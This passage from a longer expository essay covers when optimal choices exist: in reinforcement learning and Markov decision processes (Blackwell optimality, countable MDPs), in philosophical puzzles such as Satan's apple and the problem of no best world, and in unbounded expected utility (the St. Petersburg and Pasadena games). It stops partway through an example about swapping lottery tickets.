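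*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* relies on the same assumptions to guarantee that every environment has a deterministic optimal policy. Lattimore and Hutter note that they would have to settle for epsilon-optimal policies if they allowed infinitely many actions or observations, and that even these may not exist if the value of the distant future doesn't fade.

### Waiting for a better reward

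In the button problem from Wyeth and Hutter, the agent earns 1 − 1/t if it first presses at step t, with no discounting. It has only two actions at each step, so its set of policies is compact, and its reward never exceeds 1. However, a policy's value is not a continuous function of the policy. The policies "press at step 10", "press at step 100" and "press at step 1,000" are worth 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. As the pressing step increases without limit, these policies converge to "never press", which is worth 0.

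The same example shows a gap in the 2011 theorem. Lattimore and Hutter also allow agents that don't discount, as long as the expected value still to come shrinks to zero under every policy. Every policy in the button problem meets this condition, because it either presses at some step and is then finished, or never earns anything. But there is no step by which all the policies have finished. Continuity requires the remaining value to shrink at a common rate for all policies. Bounded rewards with summable discounting guarantee this.

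The button problem has a best policy if rewards are discounted. With discount factor γ, a reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t, so pressing at step t is worth γ^t × (1 − 1/t). Waiting one more step multiplies this value by γt²/(t² − 1), which is greater than 1 only while t² is less than 1/(1 − γ).

| Discount factor | Best step to press | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 10 or 11 | 0.81 |
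| 0.9999 | 100 or 101 | 0.98 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000 or 1,001 | 0.998 |

As the discount factor approaches 1, the best step at which to press gets later without limit, and the best policies approach never pressing. So discounting less and less cannot yield an undiscounted optimum here.

An agent that has a best policy at every step can still get a bad result. In a similar problem from Lattimore and Hutter, acting at step t pays t/(t + 1), and the agent cares only about the current step and the next one. At step 1 it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 at step 2, so its best plan is to wait once and then act. At step 2 it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 at step 3, so it waits again. It keeps waiting forever and earns nothing. If the agent treats its future selves as other players in a game, two arrangements are stable. It can act at the first odd step, which pays 1/2, or at the first even step, which pays 2/3.

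An agent with a constant discount factor never changes its plan in this way. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that, among discounting rules that depend only on how far off a reward is, only a constant discount factor keeps plans consistent. Many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter think it rarely causes serious trouble because few games reward waiting like this.

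### Utilities that depend on the whole history

Wyeth and Hutter generalise AIXI, the idealised agent described earlier, from maximising a sum of rewards to maximising a utility function over entire histories. They use much the same compactness argument to show that an optimal policy exists if this function is continuous.

Continuity here means that, as n grows, the first n steps of a history determine its utility more and more closely. The utilities of the best and worst continuations of those steps must both approach the utility of the actual history. Discounted sums of bounded rewards satisfy this condition. The button problem does not, because even after a million steps of waiting, the best continuations are worth almost 1, while waiting forever is worth 0.

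Many ordinary goals also fail the continuity condition. Suppose one agent gets 1 if it ever rings a bell and 0 otherwise, and another gets 1 if it never rings the bell and 0 otherwise. Neither utility function is continuous, since the bell might still ring after any number of silent steps. The agent that wants silence is still guaranteed an optimum, because the proof only needs the limiting option to be worth at least as much as the options that approach it, and permanent silence is worth more than a long silence followed by a ring. For the agent that wants the bell to ring, permanent silence is worth less, so an optimum is not guaranteed, though one exists if the agent can ring the bell now.

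Generalising the utility function also requires deciding how to value histories that stop, because some hypotheses in AIXI's prior predict only the first part of a history. One reading is that the agent dies where the predictions end, so it needs a utility for each history that ends. Wyeth and Hutter also consider reading the missing prediction as ignorance and valuing the history by its worst continuation, though they admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify such pessimism.

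Whether stopping is treated as death or as ignorance can change which policy is better. In one of the paper's examples, action 1 earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns 2, but half the time the history stops before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 if stopping is death and 4/3 if it is ignorance. The value is higher under ignorance because the worst continuation still pays 1, the lowest reward in the environment, at the step where the history stops and at every later step.

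### Finitely many states

A Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy for any discount factor. At least one optimal policy is deterministic and stationary, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state, and no policy that also uses the history does better. Ten states with three actions each allow 3^10 = 59,049 deterministic stationary policies, so an optimum can be found by searching a finite list.

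Which policy is best can depend on the discount factor. At a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 followed by 0.5 at every later step beats a reward of 1 at every step. The two are equal at 18/19, or about 0.947, and above that the steady 1 is better. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for all discount factors below 1 that are sufficiently close to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has such a policy.

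Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, outline a proof that a Blackwell optimal policy exists when there are finitely many states and policies. The value of a stationary policy, as a function of the discount factor, is a ratio of two polynomials. The difference between two policies' values is therefore either zero everywhere or zero at finitely many discount factors. With finitely many policies and states, there is a last factor below 1 at which any two policies change rank, and whichever policy is best just above it stays best all the way to 1. According to *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026), the discount factors from 0 to 1 therefore divide into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal stationary policy. The button problem has infinitely many segments and no Blackwell optimal policy, because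 waiting beats pressing at step t once the factor is above 1 − 1/t².

Blackwell optimality is more discriminating than long-run average reward, the usual criterion for agents that don't discount. The average is unaffected by anything that happens in a finite time, so (0, 1, 1, 1, …) and (1, 1, 1, 1, …) are equal under it. Blackwell's criterion ranks the second stream higher because it is worth 1 more at every discount factor. It also ranks a pair that overtaking could not. The stream that repeats 2, 0, 0, 2 is worth (1 − γ)/(1 + γ²) more than a constant stream of 1s, and this difference is positive for every discount factor γ below 1.

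However, that margin vanishes as the discount factor approaches 1, and it reflects a slight remaining impatience. The same impatience ranks (1, 0, 0, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, 0, …), a preference that Anonymity rules out. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) studies a series of criteria that run from the long-run average to Blackwell optimality. One of them, bias optimality, ignores any advantage that disappears as the factor nears 1, so it treats both pairs as ties. It still ranks (1, 1, 1, 1, …) above (0, 1, 1, 1, …). Bias optimality is probably the better choice for someone who wants no preference for earlier rewards.

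Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that above some threshold less than 1, every policy that is optimal for a given discount factor is Blackwell optimal. An agent that knows this threshold can find a Blackwell optimal policy by solving an ordinary discounted problem with a discount factor above it. But the threshold may be extremely close to 1. In the example above, raising the initial reward from 10 to 1,000 moves the crossing point from 0.947 to 0.9995. Allamigeon and colleagues cite results showing that, for some problems with n states, 1/(1 − γ) must be on the order of 2^(n/3). For 60 states that is about a million, and the computation that standard methods require grows with 1/(1 − γ).

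### Infinitely many states

Computer scientists also study Markov decision processes with a countably infinite set of states, which can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Such a process can model, for example, a program with a queue that can grow without limit. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2017) point out in *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* that even the goal of reaching a target may have no optimal strategy (their word for a policy) in such a process.

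The button problem becomes an example if its rewards are turned into probabilities. An agent on an endless ladder can climb or jump at each rung. A jump from rung n reaches the target with probability 1 − 1/n and otherwise fails permanently. The supremum of the success probability is 1, but no strategy attains it, because every jump might fail and an agent that climbs for ever never reaches the target. Jumping from rung 101 comes within 0.01 of the supremum, and it requires no memory because the agent can see which rung it is on. Donald Ornstein proved in 1969 that when the objective is to reach a target, there is always an epsilon-optimal strategy that depends only on the current state.

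Avoiding a target is easier if every state has finitely many successors. It is then optimal for the agent to always move to the successor with the best chance of staying safe, for the same reason that permanent silence was a harmless goal.

With infinitely many choices in a single state, avoiding a target becomes harder than reaching one. In an example equivalent to one in Kiefer and colleagues, someone has to cross a road every day for ever and can choose among infinitely many crossings, with a risk of death of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. No strategy eliminates the risk, since every crossing carries some. But a person who takes crossing 8 on the first day, crossing 9 on the second, and so on, has a total risk of at most 1/256 + 1/512 + … = 1/128. Starting further down the list makes the total as small as they like.

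This strategy requires the person to count the days, and the count grows without limit. Anyone with a finite memory faces a daily risk that never falls below some positive minimum, and will eventually be killed with probability 1. The supremum is therefore 1, but every finite-memory strategy scores 0. When the goal is a probability, epsilon-optimal strategies always exist by the definition of a supremum, but here no agent with a finite memory can follow one.

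A day counter is enough for the road. In 1979 the mathematician T. P. Hill asked whether a counter is always enough when the goal is to visit some set of states infinitely often. *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2019) shows that it is not, by constructing a process in which the supremum is 1 but every strategy that uses only the current state and the number of steps so far succeeds with probability 0. The process is an endless series of sections, and reaching a goal state in any section involves some risk. One extra bit of memory solves the problem by recording whether the agent has already reached a goal state in the current section. If it has, the agent avoids risk until the next section. *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) proves that a counter and one bit are also enough for a much wider family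 of goals that depend on which states keep recurring.

### Whether physics guarantees a maximum

One reply to all these examples is that no endless series of ever-better options exists. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued that a system with energy E inside a sphere of radius R has an entropy of at most 2πkRE/ħc, where k is Boltzmann's constant, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram of matter in a sphere with a radius of one metre, the limit is about 2.6 × 10^43 bits. The system would then have a finite number of distinguishable states, at most 2 raised to the power of that number.

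The reply is strong if the agent, its surroundings and the source of its rewards all fit inside such a region. No counter could then run for ever, so no device could keep giving a reward of 1 − 1/t. If a finite Markov decision process describes the region, that process has an optimal stationary policy for every discount factor and also a Blackwell optimal policy.

But the bound applies to a region of limited size and energy. It doesn't limit the size of the universe, how long it lasts, or how much of it the agent cares about. And finitely many states still allow infinitely many histories. Two states, "pressed" and "not yet pressed", are enough for the button problem if the agent cares about when the button was pressed, even if nothing in the world records it.

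A defender could answer that a physical agent can count only so far, so it has only finitely many deterministic policies. One of these is best, but which one depends on the size of the agent's memory. An agent that can count to a million should press at step one million, but with one more bit of memory it should wait until step two million.

An agent that can act at random has no best policy even if it doesn't count steps. Pressing with a probability of 1% at each step gives an expected reward of about 0.95, and lowering the probability to 0.1% raises it to about 0.993. Any smaller nonzero probability does better still, but a probability of zero earns nothing. To restore a maximum, the defender also has to assume that the agent can set only finitely many probabilities, and the best policy then depends on the smallest nonzero one.

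Limiting time as well as space and energy would remove these cases, because a finite number of steps with finitely many choices at each allows only finitely many plans. The ranking could still have gaps or cycles, which can leave even three options without a best one.

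## How to choose when every option is beaten by a better one

An agent with no best option still has to do something. In the button problem, pressing later is always better, but never pressing earns nothing. Philosophers disagree about what a rational agent would do here. They also discuss a related problem in which an agent faces an endless series of choices, chooses sensibly each time, and ends up with a terrible result.

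### One choice from an endless list

In 1983, the philosopher John Pollock described an immortal person who owns a bottle of EverBetter wine, which gets better every day. On any day, they would enjoy the wine more if they waited another day, but if they always wait, they never drink it.

*The Number Choosing Game*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a case with no waiting. A player names any finite number and receives that much utility, with no extra penalty for naming a long number. There is no largest finite number, so whatever the player names, a larger number would have been better. The same problem arises when rewards are limited. If the player may name any number below 100, then 99.9 is better than 99, and 99.99 is better than 99.9, and so on without end.

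The essay defines a perfectly rational agent as one that always takes the option with the best expected outcome, and concludes that no such agent could exist in a world that contained this game. One commenter replies that the right response is to mark the problem as unsolvable and move on, as a computer does with an optimisation problem that has no upper limit. But a player who does this must still name a number. The essay's conclusion doesn't help the player choose one either, because the same criticism applies to a player who names 2 and a player who names a trillion.

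Someone could say instead that every choice is permitted, because every number is beaten by some other number, so being beaten can't be a reason against any particular one. But this allows a player to name 1 when a trillion would have been just as easy.

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) consider someone whom God allows to live for any finite time they choose. They suggest dropping the question of which choice is rational and keeping only the ranking, on which asking for one year is better than asking for none, and two years is better than one. The ranking places a trillion years above two, but it gives no point at which to stop. They don't see settling on a number as a problem, since a donkey between two equally attractive bales of hay will go to one of them rather than starve, even though it has no reason to prefer that one.

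A fourth answer is to set a standard and permit any option that meets it. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, adopts such a rule for convenience. For some large number n, the agent may take any option within 1/10^n of the supremum if the available utilities have an upper limit, and any option worth at least 10^n if they don't. With n = 6, a player who must name a number below 100 may name any that is at least 99.999999.

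The rule doesn't specify n, and choosing n is another number-choosing game, since a higher standard gives a better result with no drawback. The standard also depends on the units, because 10^6 may be enormous on one utility scale and trivial on another. If utilities have both a lower and an upper limit, an agent can avoid this problem by aiming for, say, 99.9999% of the distance between them. Without an upper limit, there is no such distance. Arntzenius and colleagues similarly think "pick a large number" is useful advice when utility has a ceiling, because a large number then gets close to it. Without a ceiling, they think such advice makes sense only relative to an arbitrary threshold.

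The difficulty would be smaller in practice. *The Number Choosing Game* concedes that a real player would need time to say a long number and might die before finishing, so there would be a best point to stop.

### An endless series of choices

In "Trumped", a story by Arntzenius and colleagues, Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven, followed by Purgatory for ever, if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. At the end of that day God offers him another two days in Heaven, on top of the two he has already earned, for one more day in Hell. God repeats the offer each day and he always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell.

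Let a day in Heaven be worth 1, a day in Hell −1 and a day in Purgatory 0. If he accepts n deals and then refuses, he spends n days in Hell and 2n in Heaven, for a total of n. Deciding in advance how many deals to accept is therefore the number-choosing game again. Each extra deal raises the total as long as he eventually refuses, but accepting every deal is worse than accepting none.

Arntzenius and colleagues argue that his mistake is to value each deal without considering which later deals he will accept. If he is going to accept all of them, today's deal gets him nothing, because he will never collect the days in Heaven. They then describe a harder case, Satan's apple, in which the agent doesn't make this mistake.

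Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden, and staying there matters more to her than any amount of apple. In Meacham's version, the pieces are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the apple, each piece has a value equal to its size, and expulsion has a value of -10. Satan offers the pieces one at a time, faster and faster, and finishes within two minutes.

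| Pieces Eve takes | Utility |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The first | 0.5 |
| The first ten | 0.999 |
| The first n | 1 − 1/2^n |
| All of them | −9 |

Satan tells Eve to think about the first piece alone. If she takes only finitely many of the others, the first piece gives her more apple at no risk. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she has to leave anyway, and might as well have the extra apple. So she should take it, whatever she does about the rest. The same argument applies to every other piece.

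This argument fails if Eve has to decide about all the pieces at once. Arntzenius and colleagues explain why with an example about clothes. Suppose your green trousers look better than your other trousers with any shoes, socks and shirt you own. If you have finitely many outfits, one of them must be the best, and it must include the green trousers, because otherwise you could improve it by changing into them. Eve has no best set of pieces, so she can't justify taking a piece on the grounds that it belongs to the best set. She again faces a game with a supremum of 1 that no choice reaches, and taking the first twenty pieces gets her within a millionth of it.

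If she decides piece by piece, it matters how much control she has over her later choices. If she can bind herself, by committing irrevocably to a plan such as taking the first million pieces and no more, she again has a single choice from an endless list.

She may instead be unable to bind herself but believe that taking the first piece would lead her to take them all, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all. In that case, she should refuse it. This only works if her first choice influences the later ones extremely reliably. If she had even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independent of the others, she would be certain to take infinitely many.

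In the remaining case, Eve's present choice has no influence on her later ones. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is then rationally required to take every piece, and so to get herself expelled. Resolving to stop after a million pieces wouldn't help, because when she got there she would still be better off taking the next one. To make this easier to accept, they imagine that an endless line of advisers in separate cubicles decides for Eve, one piece each. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so the best advice about piece 37 is to take it. The same is true for every other piece, so Eve is expelled even though no adviser makes a mistake.

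### Whether the decision rule is at fault

Arntzenius and colleagues argue that Eve suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational. They reject a separate rule that criticises a whole sequence of choices when each choice in it is rational. They argue that people only ever face particular decisions, so a rule about the sequence could not motivate anyone.

Meacham thinks this defence of the decision rule is too weak. If Eve could bind herself, she would have more options and so face a different problem, and the rule's good result there doesn't justify its result here. He compares this defence with one offered for causal decision theory in a case known as Death in Damascus. A man has to choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death, who is very good at predicting people, is waiting in the city where she expects him to go. As soon as he settles on one city, he has reason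 to prefer the other. The defence is that he could escape this instability by tossing a coin that Death can't predict, but that doesn't help a man without such a coin.

Meacham would accept the excuse if no rule could help an agent that can't bind itself, but he describes one that does. Under his "cohesive" rule, the agent compares complete strategies using its initial beliefs and preferences, then does what the best one prescribes, or what a good enough one prescribes if there is no best. Eve may then stop after 100 pieces without binding herself, but she isn't required to. Meacham admits that the rule has odd implications in other cases. Under the rule, an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar should go there, even if they expect to start drinking, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

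The two sides disagree about whether to judge an agent by its separate choices or by its whole policy. This makes no difference in most finite problems, those without a predictor like the one in Newcomb's problem. If changing a single choice at any point would not improve the agent's policy, changing several together would not improve it either. The same holds for endless problems with bounded rewards and summable discounting, but not for Satan's apple. If Eve is going to take every piece, refusing any one of them makes her worse off, yet refusing all but the first ten would gain her almost 10. So an agent can get every choice right, given what it will do later, and still have a policy worse than doing nothing.

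Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call the cause of the problem "discontinuity at infinity". Each choice in an infinite sequence looks reasonable, but the choice that the sequence converges to is worth much less than the limit of the values of the choices in the sequence. Eve's utilities rise towards 1, but taking everything is worth −9. The button problem has the same structure.

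Another puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues shows the jump clearly. A bank gives a man ten numbered roubles at a time, on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered one he has. It repeats the offer at ever shorter intervals, infinitely many times before one o'clock. His pile grows by nine roubles with each offer, but at one o'clock he has nothing, because he burned rouble 1 at the first offer, rouble 2 at the second, and so on through all of them.

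A money pump is a series of trades, each of which the agent wants, that leaves it worse off than when it started. Someone with the cyclic preferences over flats described earlier would pay to swap Z for Y, then Y for X, and then X for Z, the flat they started with. Many philosophers take this as proof that cyclic preferences are irrational. But Eve is in a similar position, and her preferences have no obvious defect. She always prefers to take one more piece, and once she has taken them all she would pay to go back to having none. Bartha and colleagues examine solutions that appeal to binding and to the way an agent's inclinations change as it deliberates, and conclude that if these fail, money-pump arguments are invalid. A defender of the argument against cycles could perhaps limit it to pumps with finitely many trades, which would include the three flat swaps but exclude Satan's infinitely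 many offers.

### The problem of no best world

The oldest version of the puzzle concerns God's choice of which world to create. In his *Theodicy* of 1710, Gottfried Leibniz held that God created the best of all possible worlds, and would have created nothing if no world had been best. Climenhaga (2018), in *Infinite Value and the Best of All Possible Worlds*, notes that Leibniz rejected an endless series of better worlds because it would leave God without a sufficient reason for the choice. Any reason to create world 10 rather than world 9 would also be a reason to create world 11 rather than world 10. Leibniz concluded that, since a world exists, one possible world must be best.

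Many later theists have disagreed. They argue that God could always improve a world by adding one more happy person, so nobody can blame God for not creating the best one. The philosopher William Rowe used the same premise to argue that God does not exist:

1. For every world that God could create, there is a better one that God could create instead.
2. If an all-knowing being creates a world when it could have created a better one, then there could be a morally better being.
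3. So whatever world God creates, there could be a morally better being than God.

The conclusion contradicts the traditional belief that nothing could be better than God. The argument doesn't depend on the existence of suffering. *The Number Choosing Game* similarly argues that without a best option there can be no perfect chooser. Most of the debate is about the second premise. According to *God and Infinite Hierarchies of Creatable Worlds* (2006), Rowe acknowledged that he was "far from proving" it.

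Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1994), in *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World*, try to describe a creator who is a counterexample. Jove is good, all-knowing and all-powerful, and sees that there is no best world. He sets aside the unacceptable worlds, such as those where some lives are not worth living, and numbers the rest from the worst upwards. He then builds a device that picks a number at random and creates the world with that number, which turns out to be 777. Another creator, Juno, uses an identical device and gets world 999. Her world is better only by luck, so she isn't morally better than Jove.

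Thor, by contrast, creates world 888 on purpose because it is better than 777. The Howard-Snyders reply that Jove could have reasoned the same way, but would then have had to prefer 999 to 888 and 1,099 to 999, and would never have created anything. At the end of the paper, they admit that Jove could have created world 777 without the device, and they think this would not have reflected badly on him.

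The device raises its own problems. Jeremy Gwiazda argued in 2008 that Jove is almost certain to do better than Thor, since only 888 of infinitely many numbers are 888 or lower. This requires every number to be equally likely, which ordinary probability doesn't allow, because the chances would add up to more than 1 if they were positive and to 0 if they were zero. Gwiazda uses infinitesimal chances instead, but these can make each bet in a series look good when the whole series is certain to lose money. In a puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, the angel Gabriel gives each of infinitely many planets the same infinitesimal chance of being the one God picks. Satan offers him a bet on each planet: Gabriel pays $2 if God picks it, and otherwise wins $1/2 on the first planet, $1/4 on the second, $1/8 on the third and so on. Gabriel likes every bet, but if he takes them all, he is certain to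 lose $2 on one planet and win less than $1 on the rest.

With ordinary probabilities, Thor has the advantage because, for any device Jove uses, he can find a number that it will almost certainly not exceed. For example, if the device picks world n with a probability of 1/2^n, its chance of beating 888 is 1/2^888. Kraay (2006), in *God and the Hypothesis of No Prime Worlds*, makes the simpler objection that a creator could use Jove's device and add one to the result.

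Rowe (1994), in *The Problem of No Best World*, replies that Thor is better than Jove because Thor has higher standards and would not settle for world 777, which Jove was prepared to accept. Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1996), in *The Real Problem of No Best World*, ask why Thor sets his minimum at 888. If his reason is that 888 is better than 887, the same reasoning rules out 888 in favour of 889, and so on, so he never creates anything. If he has no reason, his choice is as arbitrary as Jove's. He needs a standard with some independent justification, for example that no one suffers pointlessly. The Howard-Snyders see no reason to think there are infinitely many such standards. If there are finitely many, they can stipulate that Jove already uses the highest.

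In *The Creation of a Surpassable World*, Yu (2014) argues that there is no highest standard either. Standards for worlds rest on values such as happiness, which come in degrees, so a more demanding standard is always possible. Jove then needs a second standard to decide which first standards are acceptable, a third to decide on the second, and so on, and he never gets to use his device. Yu considers the reply that the highest standard might be all-or-nothing, but says the same property could then be used to rank the worlds, and there would be a best world after all.

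That conclusion seems hasty. The standard "every life is worth living" is all-or-nothing, and infinitely many worlds could meet it while containing different numbers of happy people. But Yu is right that Jove needs a reason to stop at this standard rather than a stricter one. Meacham's rule has the same gap, since it doesn't specify how large n should be.

Another defence is that nobody is at fault for failing to do the impossible. Kraay (2010), in *The Problem of No Best World*, discusses William Hasker's version of this argument. God cannot create the best world if there isn't one. Hasker adds that God also cannot avoid doing less well than God could have done, so this is no fault either. Kraay objects that the two cases differ, because "create the best world" describes no possible task, while creating a better world than the actual one is always possible. Similarly, nobody can name the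 largest number, but a player who names 2 could have named 3. Kraay's distinction is sound, but it is a stronger reason to rank the choices than to blame Jove, who will be open to the same complaint whatever he creates.

In *No best world*, Leftow also rejects Rowe's premise, appealing to moral luck. Part of the value of a world depends on what its inhabitants freely do, which God doesn't control, so the creator of a worse world need not be a worse creator. Kraay answers that Rowe's argument concerns only what God produces, which doesn't include the inhabitants' free acts.

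### Whether infinite value restores an unsurpassable world

Climenhaga defends a weaker version of Leibniz's view, on which no world is better than ours but others may be equally good or incomparable with it. In the terms used earlier, our world would be maximal but not necessarily optimal. Climenhaga assumes that God exists, never stops creating people, and eventually brings each of them into a perfect and everlasting union with God, so the total value of the world is infinite. Climenhaga then considers two ways God might still have improved it.

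One proposed way to improve any world is to add people. But adding one person to an infinite list leaves its size unchanged, because the members of the old and new lists can be paired off exactly. The new list still might seem better, since it contains everyone on the original list and someone else. Climenhaga replies that it may not be settled which people God will create, so there may be no definite list to add to. And if something like a genetic code determines who a person is, there may be few enough possible people for God to create them all.

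The other way to improve a world is to reduce suffering, for example by making a dog's toothache slightly milder. Climenhaga argues that lives of infinite value can't become more valuable. Making particular times better needn't help anyone, since God could double the value of every day by creating the same people sooner, which would benefit nobody. Climenhaga also argues that a small change would have endless consequences, because the harm people have suffered affects how they are later reconciled with God and one another. The worlds with and without the change would therefore differ in infinitely many ways, some good and some bad, and would be incomparable.

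Rubio's *In Defense of No Best World* (2019) argues that the mistake is to give each world a single total. Rubio instead compares two worlds person by person, or experience by experience, and adds up the differences, counting someone who exists in only one world as 0 in the other. For infinite values he uses the surreal numbers, in which an infinite number ω follows the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so ω − ω = 0 and ω + 1 is greater than ω.

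In his example, a boy called Clarence eats a strawberry on his first birthday. In one world it tastes all right, which is worth 1, and in the other it tastes wonderful, which is worth 2. He soon forgets it, and nothing else changes. Both worlds contain infinitely many people who will enjoy infinite happiness, but the differences between the worlds add up to 1, so the second is better. Rubio argues that people can always be added too, because for any infinite number of people there is a larger one. No world could contain all possible people without contradiction, so some other world could always contain more.

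Adding up differences has limits too. If two worlds differ by +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on forever, the running total never settles, and rearranging the people can change how it behaves. Rubio's method is safest when only finitely many things differ, as with the strawberry, and Climenhaga doubts that a change could stay that small. But Climenhaga's objection works only if every possible improvement has endless mixed consequences, so Rubio needs just one exception. An all-powerful God could presumably improve the taste of a strawberry without changing anything else, so Rubio seems to have the better argument. He claims that infinite value gives no good reason to believe in a best world, not that he has proved there isn't one.

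## Expected utility when utilities have no upper bound

In the puzzles of the last section, each option had a definite value, but no value was the highest. If utilities have no upper limit, the expected utility of an option with infinitely many possible outcomes may be infinite or undefined. This can leave the agent unable to use expected utility to compare even two options.

### The St. Petersburg gamble

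Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The chances of these prizes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the expected value is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which has no finite total. A player who maximises expected value should therefore pay any finite price for one game, even though the prize will be 4 or less three times out of four. The infinite total depends entirely on enormous prizes. If the bank never pays more than 2^40 dollars, about 1.1 trillion, the gamble is worth only $41.

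Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in 1713. Gabriel Cramér in 1728 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 replied that an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. If utility is the square root of money, for example, the gamble is only as good as a certain $5.83. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* credits Karl Menger (1934) with the point that larger prizes bring the paradox back. Under square-root utility, prizes of $4, $16 and $64 have utilities of 2, 4 and 8. Larger prizes have the same effect for any utility function with no upper bound. Modern versions therefore state the prizes directly in units of utility.

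The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the gamble is a liar, since no bank could cover it. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson answer that the player only needs to give the offer some chance of being genuine, because one billionth of an infinite expectation is still infinite. If every option carries some tiny chance of leading to such a gamble, all the options have the same infinite expected utility. Adding 1 to every prize clearly improves the gamble, but its expected value is still infinite, so expected value can't distinguish the better gamble from the original.

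### A gamble whose value depends on the order of addition

An infinite expectation at least places the gamble above everything finite. Nover and Hájek, in *Vexing expectations*, describe a gamble that has no place in the ranking at all. In their Pasadena game, the coin again falls until it shows heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n when n is odd and loses 2^n/n when n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its chance of 1/2^n gives

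1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …,

which converges to the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. Now add the same terms in a different order, with two losses after each gain:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …

Subtracting the first loss in each group from the gain before it leaves 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is half the original series, so the total is now about 0.35.

Adding the terms in a different order can give any total. The gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses. To reach 100, someone can add gains until the total passes 100, then losses until it drops below 100, and keep alternating. The terms shrink toward zero, so the overshoots do too, and the sum converges to 100. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2011), in *Value without Absolute Convergence*, trace the problem to a failure of absolute convergence, which means that the terms have no finite total once their minus signs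 are removed.

Nover and Hájek imagine the payoffs written on a stack of cards, one for each toss. Reordering the cards doesn't change the game, so it shouldn't change the game's value. The order of the tosses might seem the natural one, and Kenny Easwaran gives a partial reason to favour the value it yields, about 0.69. Over a large enough number of plays, fixed in advance, the average payoff is almost certain to be close to that value. But a player who can decide after each play whether to continue can almost certainly make as much profit as they like, whatever each play costs.

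### A contradiction that needs no numbers

Perhaps the fault lies in using ordinary numbers, and a richer kind of number, or a ranking without numbers, would do better. An impossibility result by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, limits that hope. It concerns only a relation "better than" between lotteries, and shows that the relation can't have all of these properties:

- Antisymmetry: two lotteries are never each better than the other. In particular, no lottery is better than itself.
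- Unbounded Utilities: there is a baseline outcome Z and an endless sequence of outcomes X1, X2, X3, …, each more than twice as good as the one before. This means that an even chance of X2, and otherwise Z, is better than X1 for certain, and so on up the sequence. An even chance of X1, and otherwise Z, is also better than Z.
- Dominance: replacing every prize in a lottery with something better makes the lottery better. The prizes may themselves be lotteries, and there may be infinitely many.

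Utilities of 0 for Z and 1, 3, 9, 27, … for the sequence would fit. The proof has four steps.

1. Let L be the lottery that gives Z with a chance of 1/2, X1 with 1/4, X2 with 1/8, X3 with 1/16, and so on.
2. Replace Z with an even chance of X1, X1 with an even chance of X2, X2 with an even chance of X3, and so on, with Z as the alternative each time. Every replacement is an improvement, so by Dominance the new lottery is better than L.
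3. Work out the new chances. X1 now comes up only where Z used to, half of the time, so its chance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The chance of X2 is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, that of X3 is 1/16, and so on. The remaining 1/2 goes to Z.
4. These are the chances in L. So L is better than itself, which contradicts Antisymmetry.

The proof does not require the ranking to be complete, transitive, or representable by a utility function. A defender of unbounded utilities could give up Dominance and call lotteries like L incomparable with one another. However, a stronger version of the result uses a weaker principle: if every part of a mixture is better (or worse) than some fixed outcome, so is the mixture. This version also assumes that outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good.

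Suppose a lottery has outcomes with utilities 1, −3, 9, −27, 81, …, and probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. We can pair 1 with −3, 9 with −27, and so on. The first outcome in each pair is twice as likely as the second, so the pairs average −1/3, −3, −27, …, all worse than 0. We can also leave 1 on its own and pair −3 with 9, −27 with 81, and so on. These parts average 1, 1, 9, …, all better than 0. By the weaker principle, the same lottery is therefore both worse and better than an outcome worth 0.

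### Swapping one ticket for another

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, reach a similar conclusion by considering how a person with such preferences would act. In their example, Lin values every dollar equally and owns a St. Petersburg ticket, A. A stranger in Long Beach offers $100 plus B, a ticket to an identical game with a different coin, in exchange for A. The round trip costs $50, so making the trip to swap looks like a good deal.

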